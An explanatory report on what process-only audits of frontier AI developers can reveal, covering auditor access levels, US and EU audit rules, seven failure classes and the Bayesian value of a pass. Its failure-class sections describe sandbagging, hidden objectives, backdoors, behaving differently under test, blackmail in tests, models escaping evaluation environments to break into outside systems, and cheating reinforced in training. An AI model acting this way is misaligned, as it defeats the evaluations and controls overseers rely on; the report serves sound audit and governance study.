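# What Process-Only Audits Can and Cannot Reveal About Dangerous AI Models

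## What auditors of AI models can be given to examine

In an audit of an AI developer, an outside party examines the company or its model and compares what it finds with stated claims or standards. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Some auditors send such a system questions and study the answers, while others want to examine the numbers inside it that produce the answers. A process-only audit examines how the developer works, through its policies, records and reports, without testing the model. Nearly all of these auditors depend on what the developer agrees to hand over, and most of what it could hand over is created during the model's development.

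### How a developer makes a model

A frontier model is a neural network, which is made of many simple, connected processing units called neurons, arranged in layers. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. When a user types a question, software turns the text into numbers, and each layer transforms them and passes the result to the next. The neurons' values during this process are called activations, and they change with every input while the weights stay fixed. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

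Training sets the model's weights. The training software measures the model's error on some examples and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error. These rates of change make up the gradient. If L is the error and w is one weight, the software replaces w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size, and repeats this many times. An auditor can also keep the weights fixed and run the calculation on the input, to find which change to the input would push the model towards a chosen answer.

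Suppose a company is making a model called Juniper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages the company would go through. Staff first collect and clean the data. (OpenAI lists public information, data obtained through partners, and material from users and human trainers among its sources for GPT-5.) They also filter out some papers on viruses so that Juniper does not learn from them. The next stage is pretraining, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs much more work before it is a usable product.

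Post-training refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, staff train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, relying on human judgement or, for mathematics and code, on automatic checks. Fine-tuning can mean any further training of an existing model, and an outsider with the right access can do it too. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They save versions, called checkpoints, as they go, so "Juniper" is a series of slightly different models.

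Like other recent reasoning models, Juniper writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. This text may not accurately record what the network computed. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, which Anthropic published about one of its Claude models, describes the visible reasoning as having "an uncertain degree of accuracy".

Internal tests produce many records. Before releasing an earlier model, Anthropic let its staff use several versions and collected hundreds of observations from them, according to its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. It also ran an automatic monitor over roughly 10% of the model's actions in its coding tool. Juniper's company does much the same on a smaller scale. One night a run of hacking tasks crashes partway through. An engineer copies the partial score into the results sheet, and the server log records the crash.

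Finally, the company builds Juniper into a product by adding filters that block some inputs and outputs, and tools such as web search. It releases the product through an app and an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. The company continues to monitor and update the product after release.

### Black box, grey box, white box, and outside the box

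Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted auditors' access into four kinds, and later writers have largely adopted their scheme. With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities of output tokens or some of the activations. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers information about development and deployment, such as methods, source code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

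Each kind permits different work. The table condenses the one that Casper and colleagues drew up.

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets; attacks written by hand; attacks carried over from another model; automated search without gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks that use gradients; attacks on internal activations; study of the model's internal mechanisms; fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | No |
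| Evaluation of the developer's methods and data; tests designed to complement its own; use of its source code | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the model's parameters | No | No | Yes | No |

An "attack" here is an input, or sometimes a direct change to the activations, that an auditor designs to make the system fail. Grey-box access takes many forms, and the table treats access to output probabilities as the common case. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any white-box procedure through an interface but cannot copy the parameters. This permits everything in the white-box column except the last row.

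The outside-the-box column has a yes only where the other three have a no. This kind of access is independent of the others. An auditor can move from black-box to grey-box to white-box access without learning anything about how the company filtered its data, and can read every company policy without ever prompting the model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI ran large fine-tuning experiments to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside assessors reviewed the methods and results of those experiments but did not repeat them. Once weights are public, an auditor can be in the opposite position, with the whole model but perhaps no internal records. METR, a nonprofit that tests what models can do autonomously, marks its 2025 evaluations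 of DeepSeek and Qwen models in its *Evaluation reports* list as having had "no company involvement".

Outside-the-box access also varies widely in depth. A model card, which is a short public summary, is at the shallow end. Brundage and colleagues list much more that a company could provide, including system logs, records of computing use, board minutes, emails in which staff approved or escalated a decision, and interviews with the people who run a process. In a documentation-only audit, the narrowest kind of process-only audit, the auditor sees only the documents the developer supplies.

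Researchers draw the boundaries between these categories differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, and reserve white-box for auditors who can also change the error function that training minimises. Brundage and colleagues class custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box and the chain of thought as grey-box, whereas Charnock and colleagues class the chain of thought as black-box. A claim that an evaluator had "grey-box access" is therefore not very informative unless it lists what the access included.

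### Four auditors and one model

Say that four auditors arrive a month before Juniper's release, and the company gives each of them one kind of access and nothing more.

The documentation-only auditor receives the company's policy on when to halt a release, a summary of the data filtering, a list of safeguards, the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch, and a safety report that includes the hacking score. Nothing about the score looks unusual. The auditor cannot query Juniper or see the log of the crash, which is still on the company's server.

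A black-box auditor has API access to Juniper and can send it thousands of prompts and read the replies, possibly with the chain of thought. The company may also provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The auditor gets no internal documents, so they don't know which papers the filter removed or what the company's own tests found.

The grey-box auditor has the same laptop but also sees a probability beside each token in Juniper's replies. Suppose Juniper refuses a dangerous request, but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening with the first word of a compliant answer. The auditor can read that probability from a single reply if the interface returns probabilities for the tokens Juniper did not pick. An auditor who sees only the text of the replies would need to send the request about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing that word at least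 once.

The white-box auditor works on a machine that has Juniper's weights, a very large file of unlabeled numbers, and the software to run the model, record its activations, compute gradients and train it further. This auditor, too, does not get the records the company kept while making Juniper.

Real arrangements mix these kinds of material. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and records, so one team might see much of the material.

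### Time, and levels of access

A month is generous by the standards of the field. Charnock and colleagues treat time, model access and model information as separate dimensions. They divide information into training data, deployment configuration, internal evaluations and safety mitigations, and for each they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. For Juniper's hacking tests, minimal disclosure might be a sentence from the company saying that the results gave no cause for concern. Substantial disclosure would add the method and the sample size, and comprehensive disclosure would add the full internal report.

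From these dimensions they build three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information (examples) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters that the evaluator can switch off | Topics excluded from training, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, design of the safety filters | At least 20 business days |
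| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on custom data, control over sampling, output probabilities, filter responses | Adds detailed descriptions of internal test methods, settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom error function, full access to filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

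The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues use their access levels to try to define this vague term, matching AL1, AL2 and AL3 to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They concede that the code can be read in other ways. Their shorthand for AL1, "minimal information", is a little misleading, since the level includes the design and performance figures of the safety filters, which their own scheme mostly classes as substantial.

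The dimensions interact. An evaluator with one week gains little from a thousand extra pages of documentation, because there won't be time to read them. Output probabilities can partly make up for a short schedule, because they give steadier estimates from fewer samples.

### What evaluators had received by early 2026

Most outside evaluators had less access than AL1. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most got only black-box API access, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for only days. The deepest access the researchers knew of consisted of API testing, some non-public documents, the chain of thought, helpful-only versions, one staff interview and private assurances from the company on specific points. Developers rarely, if ever, gave evaluators access to training data or model internals.

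In November 2025, OpenAI described a somewhat more open practice. By default it offered assessors models that were ready or nearly ready for release, and it gave deeper access when an evaluation required it. For GPT-5, it gave some assessors early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the chain of thought directly. Brundage and colleagues called access to the chain of thought rare, and said that pilots offering it tended to be limited in duration and scope, sometimes to a few static examples. Both accounts can be true if only a few favoured organisations got the greater access, which seems likely.

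An evaluation from the same month illustrates what such an organisation had to work with. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks and read its reasoning traces. It also relied on written statements from OpenAI, including that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it had not independently verified them. In Casper and colleagues' terms, METR had black-box access and a small amount of outside-the-box information.

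Time was often the tighter limit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got access to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. It and the nonprofit Apollo Research sent back summaries of their initial findings on what Anthropic called "fairly short notice". Charnock and colleagues say the access lasted less than a week in one passage and one week in another, which is at most about a quarter of the 20 business days that the European code considers appropriate for most evaluations.

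By June 2026 auditors were being given only slightly more. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), along with the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and said that it had changed none of its conclusions as a result. It added that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

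## What a process-only audit is, and who requires one

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditors will examine whether a company follows its safety procedures, which they will be able to do without sending any prompts to its model.

### The definition and some hard cases

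A process-only auditor does not test the model, but the developer and others may test it extensively. The auditor may read all the developer's results, interview staff and search the server logs.

A borderline audit is process-only if, without the auditor, the model would still have produced the same outputs and nobody would have studied its internals any differently.

An auditor who reads all of Juniper's test results, including the raw transcripts, but runs no tests is doing a process-only audit. The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments was also process-only. The auditor could also recalculate Juniper's hacking score from the saved transcripts, which might well expose the run that crashed halfway. The audit would still be process-only because Juniper would not have produced anything new.

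An auditor who reruns a sample of the tests is no longer doing a process-only audit. Accountants call this reperformance and treat it as an ordinary way to check a control, but here it counts as black-box testing because it produces new evidence about the model. That evidence may be limited. Suppose the company ran 400 hacking tasks and recorded 20 of the results falsely. An auditor who reruns 20 tasks at random has about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the false records. Even if the auditor picks one, the mismatch could be due to chance, because Juniper's answers vary from run to run. Rerunning the company's own tasks is also unlikely to reveal a danger they weren't designed to find.

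An audit is harder to classify when the auditor watches an engineer run a test. It is still process-only if the test was already scheduled, but not once the auditor asks for a different one.

Security work can fall inside or outside a process-only audit. Trying to break into the server that holds the weights can be part of one, because it tests one of the company's controls. Sending dangerous requests to the finished product to see whether the filters catch them goes beyond a process-only audit, because the auditor also reads the model's responses.

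### Compliance audits, certificates and evaluations

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a rule or its own policy requires. "Process-only" refers to the kind of evidence an auditor uses, so an audit can be both. Most compliance audits of AI developers would be process-only, since most of the rules concern procedures. But if a law banned models that could pass some test of weapons knowledge, a compliance auditor would have to give the model that test. A process-only auditor can also go beyond compliance and assess whether the company's policy is good.

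Management-system certification is the most standardised assessment that resembles a process-only audit. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers an organisation's "AI management system", meaning its policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews. The company decides which of its activities to include, and a certification body then checks that the system meets the standard and that staff use it. Certificates usually last three years, with lighter checks in between. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an assessment firm, had certified its system. The standard requires a company to assess its risks and deal with them, but it lets the company decide how much risk to accept and sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

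In a model evaluation, the evaluator tests the model but may learn nothing about the company, as in METR's work on the DeepSeek and Qwen models. An embedded assessment gives assessors access, which they can use to read records, test the model, or do both.

### Checking the controls instead of the activity

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described audits of this general kind in *The Audit Society* (1997). Financial auditors had once checked a large share of a company's transactions. As companies grew, this became too expensive, so auditors took samples and relied more on the company's own systems for preventing errors. Power traced the same shift in British public services and environmental regulation in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors there often paid more attention to an organisation's systems for checking its work than to the work itself, which he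 called "the control of control".

Power thought these audits changed the organisations too. They had to work to produce records that an auditor could follow. Sometimes staff did one thing for the auditors and another for themselves, so the records no longer matched the work. Power called this decoupling. Elsewhere the demands of the audit changed the work itself. He worried that a clean audit could reassure outsiders while giving them little information. The book gives good reason for suspicion, but Power was interpreting cases, mostly British ones, and did not measure how often such audits miss something.

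Financial auditors never came to rely on controls alone, however. International auditing standards still require them to check important balances directly, no matter how good the company's controls look, for example by counting stock or writing to the bank. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer would be to test the model. A process-only audit leaves that out, so it depends more heavily on controls than a financial audit does. This difference weakens a popular comparison. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, likens AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which put their reputations behind a company's figures.

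### What each rule makes an auditor examine

Six texts matter most at the end of 2026, and two of them contain detailed audit duties. These are the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and a U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026).

| Text | Status | Outside examination | Must the outsider test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | No |
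| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | None required | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026; audits from January 2028 | Annual audit of compliance and internal controls | No |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | Independent model evaluations, with exceptions | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill; introduced in July 2026 | Annual compliance audit, plus regular judgements of adequacy at the largest developers | Not expressly |
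| White House accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | Assessment of whether controls work | Left open |

From 2028, Illinois will require a developer with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act. That section requires the company to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied and describes any material deviations. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including how it appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible, which is very close to Power's "control of control".

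The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. The act's examples are unredacted documents, and the restrictions it permits on note taking, copying and removing things suit reading documents better than testing a model, though one could argue that "materials" includes the model. The act does not mention interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

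An Illinois auditor might still have legal grounds to examine the model itself. Section 10 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, so auditing compliance with it arguably includes checking whether the company's claims about its model are true. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which in finance include direct checks. Nobody has settled what they include for frontier AI, and Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous audit.

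The Illinois act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the earlier laws as generally requiring developers to assess their risks and disclose what they find. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A company could apparently comply by stating that none took part. Illinois's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce them.

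**The European Union.** Signatories to the European code agree to evaluate models that pose systemic risk. Appendix 3 also commits them to bringing in independent outside evaluators and giving them the "appropriate" access that Charnock and colleagues tried to define. A signatory may go without these evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the signatory has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Unlike Illinois, the code does not require an annual outside audit of compliance. A company that falls under both might therefore have an outside auditor who reads its records without examining the model, and a separate evaluator who tests the model but sees few of the records.

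Section 4 of the proposed **FRONTIER Act** describes a compliance audit much like the Illinois one, except that the auditor could also demand access to staff and systems. Section 5 goes further for developers that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain a federally licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate. The bill would treat these as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

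It would be hard to judge that without good evidence of what the model can do. Yet sections 3 to 5 do not expressly require a verifier to test the model, and it could perhaps rely on the developer's own results. The Commerce Department might close this gap, since it would set the minimum requirements for assessments and approve each verifier's proposed benchmarks and methods. Verifiers would also have an incentive to test, because they could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill weakens this incentive by shielding licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

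Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to two House committees on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action by September.

**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" checks the same thing, and a board committee oversees everyone (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

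The accord itself had no dates. In early December, the six companies promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

### The case for auditing the process

Much of what can go wrong at an AI company does not show up in the model's answers. Questioning Juniper, for example, might not reveal who can copy its weights. Illinois lists ten subjects for a company's framework, including weight security, incident response, the decision to release a model and the company's own use of it.

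Recent incidents support this argument. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. To find out why an evaluation environment had internet access, an auditor would look at its network settings and talk to the engineers who built it. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor might have learned of those warnings from emails and interviews, but would not have learned of them by prompting the models.

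A process audit also exposes fewer secrets. The company does not have to transfer its weights or give the auditor a helpful-only version of the model, which could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The auditor may still need security plans and unredacted risk reports, which are sensitive too. This is presumably why the Illinois act lets companies insist that auditors read documents on the premises.

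Process audits are also easier to standardise. For example, a company may require two named executives to read the risk assessment before they approve a release. An auditor can check such a rule in much the same way at any company, and accountants and security assessors have long experience of doing so. Methods for testing models are less settled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Test results can also go out of date quickly because each one describes a particular checkpoint, while the approval procedure will probably still apply to the next release.

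Process audits should be easier to scale for the same reasons, though perhaps by less than their supporters hope. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. If he is right, a good process audit also needs scarce experts, and leaving them out is part of the reason some process audits are cheap.

Of these arguments, the one about coverage supports adding a process audit to a model evaluation. Only those about secrecy, cost and standardisation support using a process audit on its own, and they are strongest when the auditor has the least access.

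### An auditor without a defined task

Critics of the White House accord say that it does not settle what role outsiders should play. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says it leaves open who may do an assessment, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic and sells accredited AI assurance. Accreditation is among the remedies she suggests, so her company would probably gain from them, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open.

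It is unclear what counts as assessing whether a control works, as well as who is qualified to do it. If a company has a monitor meant to catch dangerous behaviour by its model, an auditor could read the minutes of the meeting that approved the monitor, or feed it an old transcript of dangerous behaviour and see whether it raises an alarm. An evaluator could try to get the model to misbehave without setting off the monitor. Any of these might count, but only the last requires the outsider to test the model. The timetable is also a problem, because the companies have promised to hire their auditors by 31 December but have given themselves until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for the controls those auditors will assess.

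A badly defined audit can be worse than no audit if people trust it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

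California has begun to regulate who may audit AI. According to the Transparency Coalition, a 2026 law called AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering an AI audit. A companion law, SB 813, has a state agency convene working groups on standards and procedures. The coalition testified at hearings on both measures. Those working groups may influence what a registered auditor would have to examine. Under the White House accord, each company can still agree on the scope of the audit with the firm it hires.

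## The kinds of failure an audit may miss, and what a pass is worth

The scope that a company and its auditor agree on determines which faults the audit could find. An auditor who reads the minutes of Juniper's launch meeting might notice that nobody had signed off on the risk assessment, but could not learn from them that Juniper can write a working computer worm. Comparing audits therefore requires a list of what can go wrong.

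### Seven classes of failure

| Failure class | What has gone wrong | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped or botched steps | Staff left out a safety procedure or carried it out badly | The process |
| False or selective reporting | The developer told outsiders something untrue, or left out results that would change the picture | The developer's statements |
| Openly shown danger | The model does something dangerous in an ordinary test | The model |
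| Latent capability | The model can do something dangerous, but only with better prompts, better tools or more training than the testers used | The model |
| Rare or triggered behaviour | The model misbehaves very seldom, or only when a particular trigger is present | The model |
| Test-dependent behaviour | The model behaves differently under test, or conceals something when asked | The model |
| Failures of surrounding controls | The filters, monitors, permissions or security around the model do not work | The surrounding system |

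Anthropic has reported a lapse in its checks on the simulated tasks, or environments, in which its models practise during training. For Claude Mythos Preview, these checks "did not catch every problematic environment in time to avoid training on it", according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This would be a process failure even if the training had not harmed the model.

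A company can report selectively without publishing a false number if it tests many variants of a model privately and publishes only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, according to a study by Singh, Nan and colleagues that MINT Research cites. If 27 equally good variants were tested and their scores varied somewhat at random, the top score would on average be about two standard deviations too high.

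The easiest fault to find in a model is danger that it shows openly. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes how models from several developers resorted to blackmail in tests that set up a conflict of goals. Anyone who ran those tests and read the output would have seen the blackmail.

Latent capability takes more work to detect. Suppose Juniper solves 8 of 40 hacking tasks when an evaluator types them in, and 25 when the evaluator adds a debugger and lets it retry. An evaluator who stopped after the first test would have recorded the result correctly but underestimated the model, because they did too little elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do.

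Even a skilled evaluator can miss rare behaviour. If Juniper leaks a password in one conversation in 100,000, an evaluator who holds 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing a leak. An evaluator can also miss a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Juniper might write safe code for everyone except one named bank, and an evaluator who never typed the bank's name would find nothing wrong.

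The controls around a model can fail no matter what the model is like. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

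One incident can involve several classes of failure. In 2026, OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was a failure of surrounding controls. MINT Research reports that OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. So something had also gone wrong in the process and in the model, and a stronger barrier around the test would not have fixed either problem.

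### What counts as test-dependent behaviour

Test-dependent behaviour includes sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. In an experiment by Meinke and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read documentation on the consequences of its score on a multiplication test. It did 16% worse when a high score would lead to "unlearning" training, which removes an ability, than when a low score would. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stresses that the prompt gave the model no other goal, so he reads the result as evidence about the model's own default motivations.

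Sandbagging and latent capability both make a model's score too low, but they need different remedies. Better tools will often raise the score of a model that lacked them, though they may do nothing for a model that is holding back.

An audit may also miss a hidden objective, which is a goal a model pursues but does not disclose when asked. Suppose Juniper steers users towards its maker's other products and denies having any preference when an auditor asks. Even if it didn't recognise the question as a test, the auditor is relying on the model's own answers, which don't match its conduct elsewhere. Sandbagging distorts the evidence in the same way, but it conceals an ability instead of a goal. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) mentions an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team with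 only API access missed.

Some cases fall on the border between triggered and test-dependent behaviour. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer and more critically when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. One could call this triggered behaviour, since the user's apparent identity sets it off and an auditor could find it by posing as someone else. It is also test-dependent, because AI lab employees are much more likely than other users to be testing the model.

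Behaviour is test-dependent if the condition that changes it tends to go along with testing, and triggered if it does not. The backdoor counts as triggered behaviour because tests don't tend to mention the bank's name. The Transluce result is better classed as test-dependent because an AI lab's name does tend to go along with testing. More prompts, and more varied ones, improve the odds of finding an ordinary trigger, but they won't help much if every prompt looks as though it came from an evaluator.

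### Error and deception

Juniper's results sheet contains a score from a hacking run that crashed partway through. If the engineer copied it by mistake, the company's safety report contains an error. If a manager noticed the crash and kept the score because it looked reassuring, the report is deceptive, even though the number is the same. Financial auditors make the same distinction. Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 240 (Updated October 2024)* (2024), the Irish standard on fraud, a misstatement is fraudulent if the action behind it was intentional and involved deception.

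Honest mistakes usually leave evidence. If a server crashes, for example, the log still records it, and the engineer would probably explain it if asked. A dishonest manager could delete the log and tell the engineer what to say. Willoughby writes in *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* that forgery, deliberate failure to record transactions and false statements to the auditor all make fraud harder to detect than error, and collusion makes it harder still. Checking a sample of records also works less well against fraud, because someone who can guess which records the auditor will open can keep those clean, whereas accidental errors are as likely to turn up in the sample as anywhere else.

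Financial auditors cannot use this as an excuse. IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that they must plan their work to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement due to fraud, although the company remains mainly responsible for preventing fraud. Reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence, short of certainty.

AI auditors have an additional problem, because a model can give misleading results without anyone at the company knowing. Checks for human dishonesty would find nothing, since the company reports the results in good faith, the staff answer every question truthfully, and the records all agree. Philosophers dispute whether a model can intend to deceive, but an auditor only needs to know whether the results would have been different outside the test.

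### When an auditor finds nothing

A model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it, and Seth and Sankarapu build their argument on this point. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check behind it, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it, though such a claim may still be true. They think behavioural tests can show that a model has some capability, but cannot rule out a hidden objective. They think ruling one out requires evidence from inside the model, but concede that the methods for getting this evidence are not yet mature enough to do so on their own.

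Behavioural tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective. But a clean result can still make one somewhat less likely, and an auditor would want to know by how much.

What an audit can find also depends on its scope. In the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, so if the report identifies no fault in the training process, that is not evidence that there was none.

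*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a way to correct for an incomplete search. It separates observed alignment, audited alignment (which also counts the failures an audit uncovers) and true alignment. If an audit finds X failures and detects a known share p of those that exist, X/p is a reasonable estimate of the total. An audit that finds 6 failures would imply about 10 in total if it detects 60% of them, and about 60 if it detects 10%. When p is unknown, audited alignment is only an upper limit on true alignment. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, if p falls as AI systems grow, audited alignment can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero.

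Correcting for the detection rate does not help an auditor who finds nothing, because zero divided by any rate is still zero. That auditor has to compare how often dangerous models pass the audit with how often safe ones do.

### What a pass is worth

The comparison uses Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe:

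odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass given dangerous) / P(pass given safe)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. If dangerous and safe models pass equally often, it equals 1 and a pass gives no evidence about whether a model is dangerous. The closer it is to zero, the more a pass should reassure us.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, so the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 9, and 95% of safe models pass any audit. If 90% of dangerous models pass a document review, the odds that a passing model is dangerous are 1/9 × 0.90/0.95, or about 0.105. That is a probability of about 9.5%, barely below the initial 10%. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 such models, 100 of them dangerous.

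| Audit | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 90 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 9.5% | 18% |
| Test of the model | 30 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 3.4% | 61% |
| The same test, when models recognise it | 85 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 9.0% | 25% |

Passing the test is much more reassuring than passing the document review, but only slightly more so once models recognise the test. A regulator who doesn't realise that models recognised it will put the risk at 3.4% when it is really 9%. A fail remains informative in all three cases, so an audit can still help catch some bad models even when a pass gives little reassurance.

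The likelihood ratio also depends on what "dangerous" means. The document review might be good at finding skipped steps. If only 40% of companies that skipped a step passed, a pass would lower the chance of that failure from 10% to about 4.5%. But the auditor might learn almost nothing about latent capability from the same review. A pass therefore has a different value for each of the seven failure classes, and a company that quotes it as one overall verdict encourages readers to apply the highest value to all seven.

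A second audit helps only if it can catch dangerous models that the first one missed. Suppose that 30% of dangerous models pass each of two tests. If the misses are independent, a model that passes both has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If the same 30% pass both, perhaps because those models recognise both tests, the chance stays at about 3.4%, the same as after one test.

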